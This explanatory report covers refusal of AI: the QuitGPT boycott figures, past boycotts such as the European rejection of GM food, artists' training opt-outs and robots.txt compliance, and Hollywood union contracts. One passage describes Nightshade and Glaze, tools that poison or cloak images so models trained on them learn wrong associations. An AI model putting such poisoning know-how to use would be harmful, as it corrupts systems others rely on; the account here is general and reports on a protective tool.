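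QuitGPT's organisers set out their terms in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. They also want the company to refuse any use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The boycott targets only OpenAI, and the organisers said they were "not an anti-AI movement".

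Reports of the campaign mix several kinds of number.

| Figure | What it counts | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 (February) | Pledges on the website by people who had cancelled or would cancel | Over 50 million subscribers |
| 295% (28 February) | Rise in American deletions of the app since the day before | No published number of deletions |
| 2.5 million (early March) | Cancellations, pledges and shared posts, added together | 900 million weekly users |
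| 200,000 (later) | The organisers' own estimate of the subscriptions they ended | Over 50 million subscribers |

The 295 per cent figure comes from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for Sensor Tower, which estimates how many people use each app. For every 100 Americans who deleted ChatGPT on the Friday, about 395 did so on the Saturday. Without the number of deletions, nobody can calculate what share of users left. Deleting the app also does not cancel a subscription, and people can reinstall it.

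Lee's other figures for that weekend are less dramatic. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and a further 5 per cent on Sunday, but were then only 2 per cent down on the previous week. Some of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip. Website visits fell more, by 17 per cent on the week. Users deleted the app at about three times the earlier rate until at least 3 March, so the anger lasted longer than a day. But ChatGPT's worldwide users rose by 3 per cent on Monday 2 March.

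The campaign's total always combined several measures. Farrant (2026) reported an early claim of 1.5 million people, which included cancellations, sign-ups and social media posts. A few days later, *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (FOX 13 News, 2026) gave a figure of 2.5 million, counted the same way. Even if all 2.5 million had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost 0.3 per cent of its weekly users. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reported that the claim had reached 4 million by June, based on signatures, share counts and app usage data.

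The organisers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations is the most useful figure because it measures lost customers, but Psst.org had not verified it. If it is right, QuitGPT led about 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's subscribers to cancel, based on the total of 50 million given in eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). At $20 a month each, that comes to $48 million a year in revenue. The organisers also said that deletions had risen by almost 600 per cent, twice Sensor Tower's figure, and that they had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, although its shares were not publicly traded.

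ChatGPT's growth after the boycott looks much like its growth before. It took almost five months to grow from 800 million weekly users to 900 million, which it reached at the end of February. On 31 July, five months later, OpenAI said it had passed a billion active users, though CTV News notes that this total included its other products. The company had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), so it had missed its target before most people had heard of QuitGPT.

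Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half*, reports Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from more than half in January to 46.4 per cent at the end of May, when Google's Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Claude 10.3. Pearl mentions other troubles that year, including new advertisements in ChatGPT and OpenAI's turn towards business customers. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) cites a Sensor Tower analyst who credited the rivals' growth to better models and more favourable public opinion of the companies.

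The boycott can directly explain little of the shift. Claude had 245 million monthly users by May, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). If all 4.5 million people QuitGPT eventually claimed had moved to Claude, they would have been less than 2 per cent of those users. The publicity probably brought Claude more users than the boycotters who switched to it.

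Many people who left ChatGPT switched to another AI product instead of abstaining. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on the day ChatGPT deletions surged, and in-app spending on it rose by about a quarter or more both that day and the day before. The organisers recalled friends telling them, "I'll just switch." Those who chose Gemini were still using a product from a Pentagon supplier.

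OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement three days after announcing it, before any loss of subscribers could have shown up in its accounts. If users influenced the change, they and the company's own staff did so by making the agreement embarrassing. Those three days of bad publicity seem to have had more visible effect than the later months of campaigning.

### What boycotts usually achieve

QuitGPT's result fits what researchers know about other boycotts. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of American companies that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. By his estimate, the company conceded something in roughly a quarter of them. The share for all boycotts is probably lower, because newspapers ignore most of the hopeless ones.

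King found that press coverage mattered more than the number of participants in whether companies gave in to a boycott. Companies were also more likely to give in if their sales or reputation had already been slipping, which makes it harder to credit the boycott for their concessions. In a later study, King found that a target's share price fell by up to about 1 per cent for each day of national newspaper coverage, even though the typical boycott had little effect on sales.

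Economists can disagree even about whether a boycott reduced sales. In 2003, some Americans called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that the boycott cut sales by 26 per cent at its peak and by 13 per cent over six months. Orley Ashenfelter and two other economists found no boycott effect. They argued that sales of French wine normally drop after the Christmas holidays and that French wine had been losing ground in America for years. This dispute is a reason for caution about the 295 per cent figure, which compares one day with the day before.

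Social media campaigns can even raise sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells Latin American food in the United States, praised President Trump. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales then rose by 22 per cent, because Trump's supporters bought more and its core Latino customers did not buy noticeably less. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Claude's downloads also jumped because people approved of a company's stand, but Claude continued to grow, so it must have kept users for reasons other than politics.

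The clearest success was an Israeli boycott of cottage cheese, organised on Facebook in June 2011 after a steep price rise. Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel estimated that demand would have been 30 per cent higher at the start without the boycott. The manufacturers cut their prices almost at once, and prices were still low six years later. The economists calculated that the companies could have earned more by charging more, and suggested that the companies feared another boycott or new regulation. The boycott was over price rather than conscience, but it shows that a company can keep responding to a threat long after its customers have come back.

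QuitGPT's organisers quoted the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who says that "the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow, and they are easy". Boycotts of cottage cheese and ChatGPT both fit this description, and replacing ChatGPT takes only a minute. But a boycott is usually easy to join because another company sells a similar product, and customers who want to hold back the technology itself need a substitute made without it.

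### Genetically modified food in Europe

European shoppers had such a substitute for genetically modified (GM) food, although many bought GM food at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary purée, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans.

Later that year American soybeans reached Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed, so shoppers could no longer choose between them. They also had little reason to trust official reassurances. In March the British government had admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society judged his experiment flawed the following year, but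 by then newspapers were warning of "Frankenstein foods".

The British frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in May 1998. In March 1999 Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer joined Carrefour of France, Migros of Switzerland and other chains to look for non-GM suppliers. In late April Tesco, Unilever and Nestlé announced within days of one another that they would drop GM ingredients in Britain. The GM tomato purée disappeared from shops too. The changes cost the companies little, since they could still buy non-GM soybeans from Brazil, which had not yet legalised GM ones.

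European governments were also resisting GM crops. The European Union approved its last GM crop of the decade in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The freeze lasted until May 2004.

Companies soon did less GM research in Europe. Applications to run field trials there fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001, while American trials continued at around a thousand a year. Firms on both sides of the Atlantic had access to the same science, so the difference must have come from politics and markets. In a survey for the European Commission, about 60 per cent of the companies that replied had cancelled GM projects in the preceding four years.

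The refusal also changed what American farmers could grow. Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, had sold an insect-resistant potato since the mid-1990s but dropped it in 2001, after McDonald's and the big makers of chips and crisps told their suppliers not to use it. In 2004 it shelved a wheat that could survive its weedkiller. North American farmers had feared losing customers in Europe and Japan, who had said they would not buy it. No country allowed farmers to grow GM wheat commercially until Argentina did in the 2020s.

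In a 2009 article in *Nature Biotechnology*, Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett looked for a wider effect. They traced genetic changes meant to improve the crop itself, such as its nutrition, taste or ease of processing, from the laboratory through field trials to the market. This pipeline grew until about 1998 and then shrank, and very few of the products reached the shops. The decline coincided with Europe's retreat, but also with a wave of mergers among seed companies, and some projects may simply have failed.

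By contrast, crops modified to help farmers by resisting insects or tolerating weedkillers now cover more than 200 million hectares worldwide, and most of the harvest becomes animal feed, fuel, oil or fibre. If Graff and colleagues are right about the cause, European refusal pushed genetic modification towards uses that shoppers don't see without stopping it, and held back the products with the most to offer consumers.

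### Shoppers, rules or trade?

Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux ran an experiment in which French consumers bid real money for food. When the food was genetically modified, 35 per cent refused it at any price, 23 per cent did not care and 42 per cent would buy it if it was cheap enough. Opinion polls at the time had suggested far more opposition. But a supermarket would not have needed a majority of shoppers to object before it dropped genetically modified ingredients, because losing even a few regular customers would have cost it more than it could save on soya flour.

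A rival explanation for the freeze is trade protection. The freeze nearly ended American maize exports to Europe, which the US government estimated were worth about $300 million a year, and so protected European farmers from competition. Graff and Zilberman had argued in an earlier paper that European chemical companies, which lagged behind in biotechnology, also had little reason to defend crops that threatened their pesticide sales. The pattern of imports supports the trade explanation, since Europe grows plenty of maize but very little soya, and it kept importing GM soya for its livestock throughout the freeze.

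However, fear of losing customers explains why supermarkets and food manufacturers withdrew better than farmers' interests do. These companies gain from cheap ingredients and had no crops to protect, yet most of the large British ones had acted before the five governments made their declaration. Trade and farming interests probably help explain why the governments joined in and why the freeze lasted so long. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay, but by then the EU was approving GM crops for import again.

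From 1998 the EU required labels on food that contained GM soya or maize, and many manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label. But the rules have never covered meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. Europe imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soya meal a year, most of it genetically modified, and customers who would refuse a GM biscuit unknowingly buy pork from pigs that ate it.

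Almost three decades after the supermarkets withdrew, European farmers can plant only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain. In 2012 the German company BASF gave up developing GM crops for the European market and moved its plant science headquarters to North Carolina. A 2015 law lets each member state ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and 17 countries and four regions used it that year.

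Gene editing has weakened the refusal of GM food. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old GM rules also cover plants whose own genes a breeder has edited. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt most edited plants that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding, except those that tolerate weedkillers. The formal votes were due in 2026, and the new rules would apply two years later. The agreement requires labels on bags of seed but not on food, so shoppers will not be able to tell from the label which foods to avoid.

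### Why AI is harder to boycott

Supermarkets could take GM soya out of a biscuit without changing how it tasted, but the companies that stand between AI developers and the public are mostly adding AI to their products. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) lists email, banking and maps among the services that now contain it. In the King's College London poll, 70 per cent of people thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Kate Devlin, a co-author of the report, argues that people cannot meaningfully consent to AI unless they can choose when it applies to them and opt out where it matters.

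In the spring of 2026 OpenAI said that businesses brought in more than 40 per cent of its revenue, and it expected them to match consumers by the end of the year. An office worker who objects to a chatbot cannot cancel the employer's contract, but can campaign for the employer to do so, and may achieve more for the same effort than by cancelling a personal subscription. One QuitGPT supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to drop a contract worth more than $1 million a year. About 4,000 individual subscribers pay that much, so ending the contract would cost OpenAI as much revenue as 2 per cent of all the cancellations the campaign claims.

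Most people use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI might once have saved money when they left, but they now see advertisements. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that these ads reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion within 200 days of their launch. Spread over more than a billion weekly users, that is roughly one dollar per user per year, compared with $240 from a subscriber. Free users may also be starting to count for less in forecasts of demand, since Radar Digital cites a Bloomberg report that Brockman has told staff to focus less on the number of users and more on the present value of future revenue.

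In June 2026 nearly 150 French public figures called for a boycott of all generative AI. Clubic's *Annie Ernaux, Hervé Le Tellier, Enki Bilal* (2026) names the Nobel laureate Ernaux, the novelist Le Tellier and the comics artist Bilal among them. The signatories, who also included lawyers and elected politicians, worried about people's mental abilities and their emotional dependence on chatbots. They also objected to the use of creative work without consent, AI's environmental cost and the loss of secure jobs in the arts.

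The liberal website Contrepoints ridiculed them the same day in Carbon's *Quand les gauchistes veulent boycotter l’intelligence artificielle !* (2026), which described them as people with petitions in their blood who enjoy nothing more than grand warnings of imminent danger. Three weeks later, Clubic's *Boycotter l’IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) was more sympathetic. It accepts much of the diagnosis but doubts that individual refusal can stop AI when it is spreading through ordinary software and companies are deploying it themselves. It suggests fighting through law and regulation instead.

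Clubic is probably right that the boycott will not cut AI use much. A call to refuse a whole technology also has no single target that could end the dispute by giving in. But refusal and regulation can reinforce each other, as they did with GM food. Customers' reluctance gave supermarkets a reason to withdraw it and governments some political cover for the freeze, and the labelling law then made it easier to keep refusing. The French signatories are well known enough to attract press coverage, which King found to matter more than numbers, but they have no equivalent of the supermarkets to persuade.

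A narrower French appeal followed in November, when several hundred scientists called for a boycott of generative AI in doctoral theses, according to La Relève et La Peste's *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l’IA générative* (2026). They said they were already seeing weak arguments, a decline in creativity, and papers that AI had written or reviewed. They addressed their demand to universities' doctoral schools, which can set conditions for the students they train.

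## Artists and writers who withhold their work

The French writers and artists who called for a boycott of generative AI in June 2026 can abstain from using it, and they can try to keep their books and drawings out of its training data. Keeping work out of training resembles a drug company's refusal to supply prisons, except that AI companies can usually copy the work without asking, so artists have to prevent the copying.

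People often refuse to use AI or refuse to let companies train it on their work, but not both. A novelist may let a chatbot draft letters and still object when a company trains a model on the novels. An illustrator who has never used AI may have drawings in every large collection of training images. Artists can decide for themselves not to use AI, but keeping their work out of training data depends on what other people do.

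### Why artists refuse, and what it costs them

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, the study of queer artists mentioned earlier, gives the most detailed account of artists' reasons. Its researchers interviewed 15 people in the United States between March and May 2024. Only one made a living mainly from art, and about half belonged to fan communities. The researchers also invited people who liked AI, but eight participants never used it and six rarely did. A group of volunteers this small cannot show how common these views are.

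The artists' main concern about training was consent. One compared training to tracing. Fan artists condemn people who copy another artist's drawing line by line, but many trace templates published for that purpose. By that standard, a model trained on the work of willing artists would be acceptable. Another interviewee thought consent would help but worried that the model might still produce images that demean other people. A third did not trust companies to respect an artist's choice to opt out.

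The artists' objections to using AI in their own work had more to do with labour and how people make art. They thought managers would use it to cut jobs or shorten deadlines, and some said it separated a picture from the person behind it. Many allowed exceptions. A science-fiction writer who would never let AI write her stories used it to look things up and edit pitch letters. Others minded it much less when nobody made money from the result.

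One artist had stopped putting art online and showed it only in person, which kept it from AI companies but also from nearly everyone else. Fan-fiction writers put notes at the top of the page asking people not to use their stories for AI, though the interviewee who described this doubted that it would stop anyone.

Artists also tried to keep AI images out of their communities by looking for signs such as extra fingers and calling out whoever had posted the image. This led to false accusations. One interviewee had friends who now drew in a more distinctive style or filmed themselves drawing to prove the work was theirs. Image generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so checking for extra fingers is even less reliable now, and artists who have never used AI still have to spend time proving it.

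### How a training opt-out works

Most text for training language models comes from crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages. A well-behaved crawler first checks a file called robots.txt, in which the site's owner lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site they should not visit. Search engines have used the file since the 1990s. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, an owner adds two lines, one naming GPTBot and the other disallowing the whole site. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that GPTBot would follow these instructions, and other companies made similar offers. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), owners can tell Google and Apple not to train on their pages by disallowing "Google-Extended" or "Applebot-Extended", while still allowing the companies' ordinary crawlers to visit.

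The file is a request, and it works only if the crawler identifies itself accurately and its operator chooses to comply. Only the site's owner can edit it, so an illustrator whose pictures appear in a customer's shop or on a social network cannot change it. It also does not protect copies on other sites or pages that a company has already collected.

Registries try to solve the problem of ownership by listing works instead of websites. In 2022 the start-up Spawning, whose founders include the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, released a tool for searching LAION-5B, a list of almost six billion links to captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. Artists could find their pictures and opt them out of training. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, promised to leave those pictures out of the third version, and by March 2023 the registry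 held about 80 million, most of which platforms had entered in bulk. But each entry covers a picture at only one web address, so copies elsewhere stay available, and other developers can ignore the registry. OpenAI promised to release its own tool for registering works by 2025 but missed the date.

European Union law gives some opt-outs legal force. A 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For work published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Copying a work despite a valid reservation can infringe copyright. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting reservations.

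However, research organisations may copy works for scientific purposes even if the owner objects, and courts are still working out which reservations of rights are valid. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B, over a picture on an agency's website whose terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated copying. A Hamburg court ruled against him in 2024 because LAION had copied the picture for research. An appeal court agreed in December 2025, and also found that a reservation in ordinary language was not machine-readable in 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

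Newer signals let owners state which uses they accept. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, is drafting a vocabulary that would let a site, for instance, allow search but refuse AI training. The group's charter excludes enforcement. Chowdhury proposes a system that would make crawlers prove their identity and state their purpose before receiving a protected page, but accepts that no such system can control what a company does with the page afterwards.

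Cloudflare, which delivers and protects pages for more than a fifth of all websites, can refuse to send a page to a crawler. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare's customers could block crawlers separately for search, for training and for AI agents acting on a person's behalf. From 15 September, Cloudflare was to block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, for sites new to its service. A crawler used for both search and training would have to meet the stricter of the two rules, which could shut out Google's main crawler. Blocking that crawler is a serious step for a small site, since Google supplies about 88 per cent of the visits that search engines and other platforms send to websites, according to a figure Chowdhury cites.

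Sites that block AI crawlers but still allow Google's can also lose traffic. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

### Which crawlers obey

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that many developers use, followed robots.txt. But TollBit, a company that helps websites detect and charge AI bots, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that 13 per cent of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed. Digiday reported that the figure had reached 30 per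 cent by the fourth quarter.

TollBit gains business when publishers worry about bots, but both findings can be right because they cover different traffic. TollBit also counts page fetchers, which load a page when a chatbot needs it to answer a question. OpenAI and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, say robots.txt may not apply to fetchers because a person asked for the page. Anthropic says its fetcher obeys robots.txt. So the large companies' training crawlers seem mostly to comply, while a growing number of requests come from bots whose makers do not consider them bound by it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that fetched pages may still end up in training if a company trains on its users' conversations.

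Some crawlers also hide. Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to reach sites that had refused its declared ones.

### How much of the web refuses

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured the early spread of opt-outs across 14,000 websites behind three widely used training collections, following each site's rules back to 2016. The study was done for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data. It counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, so that large sites weighed more than small ones. The share of tokens from sites that fully refused at least one AI developer or web archive rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent by April 2024.

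Later counts use different samples. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared news sites with misinformation sites. Zyte, which published *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), sells web data.

| Date | Sites | Share that refuse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | All sites in three training collections, by tokens | 5–7% refuse at least one AI developer or archive | Longpre and colleagues |
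| April 2024 | Largest sites in those collections, by tokens | 20–33% refuse at least one AI developer or archive | Longpre and colleagues |
| May 2025 | 3,369 reputable news sites | 60% refuse at least one AI crawler | *Is Misinformation More Open?* |
| Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Million most visited sites | 10.6% refuse GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Thousand most visited sites | 25.2% refuse GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
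| 2026 | Popular sites | 12.7% refuse AI crawlers by name, and another 27.2% refuse all crawlers | Zyte |

The rows do not form a trend, but together they show that refusal is most common among large sites and news publishers. Many of the sites in Zyte's 27.2 per cent may have no view on AI, since a rule against all crawlers blocks AI crawlers only incidentally. The blocks also affect researchers. In 2024, sites holding 13.3 per cent of the tokens from the largest sites in one collection blocked Common Crawl, which researchers use as well as companies.

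Sites that refuse AI crawlers also differ from those that stay open. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55 per cent of news outlets rated high for factual reporting refused GPTBot, against about 4 per cent of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that only 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites refused at least one AI crawler. If developers respect every opt-out and do nothing else, their data could shift towards less reliable sources. In FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl's archive, the share of tokens from highly rated news outlets fell from 0.46 per cent in the 2020 release to 0.26 per cent in the 2025 release, though other changes to the web could account for some of that fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the educational quality of the text overall.

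### What a model loses without the refusers

Researchers usually measure the loss by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes the sites that opted out. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* with models of 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the more educational pages in FineWeb, and removed every page from a site that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed them when the page was collected. This removed 8 per cent of the tokens.

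Each model trained on 100 billion tokens. Averaged over ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the pages scored 42.5 per cent, and the model trained without pages whose owners had opted out scored 42.8. The difference is noise. It depends on one test with two possible answers, where guessing scores about 50 and the models scored 52.2 and 57.5 respectively. Without that test, the model that respected opt-outs scores 0.3 points lower than the other. Fan and colleagues then also removed the pages of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the average was 42.6.

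The refusals changed the data little, mostly because other sites supplied much of the same material. Some republish articles, and many report the same facts in their own words. Without the sites that refused, the share of documents containing a long passage that matched The New York Times fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent, so about three-quarters of the matches remained. The mix of subjects also hardly changed, because thousands of smaller sites cover the same subjects as the few large ones that refused.

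The loss was larger where good substitutes are scarce. The model trained without the refusers' pages did worse on facts from tables and lists, which are common in scientific and medical pages, and at spotting subtly falsified claims. Medicine showed the most consistent gap. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens without the refusers' pages and continued its training with or without the missing medical pages. The version trained with them scored 63.0 per cent on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4 for the version without, and 46.9 compared with 44.5 on a set of health and science facts. Restoring news pages made no consistent difference.

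These models were small and did little better than guessing on several tests, so the results may not show what a larger model would learn from the missing pages. Opt-outs have also spread since January 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that more than 20 per cent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that had barred Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025. The old copies remain in the dataset, so a developer who wants to respect the sites' current wishes has to remove them.

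At least one group of developers has respected opt-outs at a scale well beyond Fan and colleagues' experiment. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open language models from Swiss universities, the larger with 70 billion parameters. The developers applied opt-outs retroactively, removing text from sites that now refuse the main AI crawlers. English lost more text than other languages.

### Pictures that resist training

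Visual artists can also alter their images with Glaze, a tool that Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released in March 2023. Glaze makes small changes that people barely notice but that cause a model to process the image as if it were in a different style. A model might process a charcoal portrait as an abstract painting, for example. Someone who trains a model on an artist's glazed portraits to imitate them should then get the wrong style. Artists whom the group asked to judge the results considered the imitation unsuccessful more than 90 per cent of the time.

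Nightshade, released by the same group in January 2024, alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns a false connection between a word and an image, such as associating "dog" with something closer to a cat. In the group's tests, fewer than a hundred altered pictures could spoil a model's response to one word. The group wanted to make ignoring artists' wishes more expensive for companies than licensing pictures.

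Artists had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by the middle of 2025, although this is not the number of users. Cara, a social network for artists that bans AI images and offers Glaze to its members, grew from about 40,000 users to more than 650,000 in one week in June 2024, after artists learned that Meta would train on their Instagram posts. Other researchers have since shown that people can remove much of the protection. Nobody has publicly traced a fault in a commercial image generator to Nightshade, and developers can filter their data or buy unaltered pictures. One of the queer artists hoped the altered pictures would get through anyway, because the resulting models might produce something unexpected.

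### What the writers and actors won

Unlike illustrators, Hollywood's writers and actors have unions that can stop most of a profession from working at once. In the labour formula, a strike keeps Es low because the unions punish members who take the strikers' places. The writers struck for 148 days from May 2023 and the actors for 118 days from July, mainly over pay but also over AI.

The contracts that ended the strikes dealt mostly with AI in production. A studio may not count text from an AI as a writer's work or make a writer use AI, though a writer may use it with the studio's permission. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* notes that the studio must also disclose when material it gives a writer came from AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won actors the right to give consent and be paid when a producer makes a digital replica, a computer-generated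 copy of their voice or appearance. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* describes the terms as a "starting point".

Neither contract stopped companies from training AI on old scripts and films. Individual screenwriters could not easily refuse this, because studios normally own the scripts they pay for. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the Writers Guild of America (WGA) could still challenge such training.

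Under the guild's contract that took effect in May 2026, a company must notify the guild in writing when it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system that generates material, according to the guild's own summary (WGA, 2026). The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The studios refused its demand for compensation, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). Writers can therefore find out that a studio has sold their work for training, but they cannot stop the sale or claim a share of the money.

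The actors negotiated mainly over synthetic performers, characters that AI generates without copying a particular actor. The best known is Tilly Norwood, whom a production company presented in 2025 as an AI actress. SAG-AFTRA wanted producers who used a synthetic performer to pay the union what a human actor would have cost, a proposal nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected it. Instead, they agreed not to cast a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play unless it added "significant additional value".

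The contract does not define that phrase. A producer has to show that the synthetic performer would be better than both a real actor in person and a replica of that actor, which the actor would have to consent to and be paid for. If the union disagrees, it can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than the actor's fee. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which would disrupt most shooting schedules. He thinks this will deter producers in much the same way as the tax.

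Members approved the contract in June with 91.42 per cent of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026). Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) put turnout at about 19 per cent, so roughly 17 per cent of eligible members voted in favour. Neither union went on strike in 2026.

There is little evidence yet on whether the clauses have changed what studios do. Two studio sources told TheWrap that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. The actors may therefore have won a restriction on something nobody was about to do, as the KAIST boycotters perhaps did. Studios have used AI for other jobs where it saves money. Netflix said in 2025 that it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the Argentine series *The Eternaut*, and that the work took a tenth of the usual time. The contracts for writers and actors don't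 protect the visual effects artists who would otherwise have done that work.

### Labels for human work

Some writers and film-makers who keep AI out of their own work want buyers to know. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began letting its members put a "Human Authored" mark on books whose text they had written themselves, though they may use AI for minor help such as checking spelling. The credits of the horror film *Heretic* (2024) state that its makers used no generative AI, and those of the television series *Pluribus* (2025) state that humans made it.

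Experiments suggest that labels that mark work as human-made may lead people to value it more. In 2023 Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found that people valued a picture less when they believed AI had made it, even if they could not tell it from a human's. But buyers have to trust the label. Inspectors can visit an organic farm, whereas the Authors Guild mostly relies on the author's word, and nobody can dependably detect AI in a finished text. The queer artists study warns that a simple label hides whether an artist used AI for a whole picture or a small part of it, and that compulsory proof would burden artists who prefer to keep their methods private.

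If the labels gain enough trust, they could support a market for human work alongside a much larger one for AI work, as vegan products sell alongside meat. They would not reduce what AI companies can train on, and might even help those companies find human text to collect.

### Who gets paid

Publishers' opt-outs have often started negotiations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, Le Monde and The Washington Post blocked the popular AI crawlers except those of OpenAI, which had paid for licences. The owner of The Wall Street Journal and The Times reportedly expected more than $250 million over five years. Publishers who would admit any crawler for the right price are closer to workers on strike over pay than to conscientious refusers, so blocking rates overstate refusal on principle.

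Companies have also put a price on authors' consent. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $5,000 per book, to be split with the publisher, to let Microsoft use their books in AI training for three years. Each author could decline. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book for some 480,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

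Anthropic's settlement was mainly for piracy rather than for training without consent. The judge had already ruled that it was lawful to train on the books, and to buy printed copies and scan them. Under that ruling, an author who turned down a licence could not stop a company from buying a second-hand copy and training on it. Anthropic promised to destroy the pirated files but did not have to retrain any model.

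Music companies obtained more because they own most commercially important recordings, which leaves AI companies few substitutes. In October 2025 Universal Music settled with Udio, which generates songs from written requests, and Udio immediately stopped users from downloading the songs they made. A month later Warner Music settled with Udio's rival Suno, which agreed to replace its models with ones trained on licensed music. Under that settlement, artists would choose whether their voices and likenesses could appear in new songs. The settlements cover how companies train and sell models as well as who gets paid, but by licensing their music, the music companies also helped the technology to continue.

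Elsewhere, there is little evidence that refusal has altered training. The large developers have added opt-outs that did not exist before 2023, and their training crawlers mostly seem to honour them. They do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether they also remove copies collected before an opt-out, as the developers of Apertus did. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who obeyed opt-outs would lose little general ability. If so, refusers have little power over developers, but developers also have less excuse for ignoring them.

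Withholding probably matters more for new work than for old. A chatbot needs today's pages to answer questions about today's news, and copies of those pages may take time to appear elsewhere. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has been testing a system that can respond to an AI crawler's page request with a price instead of the page. In July 2026, it announced an experiment with paying publishers when an AI answer uses their content.

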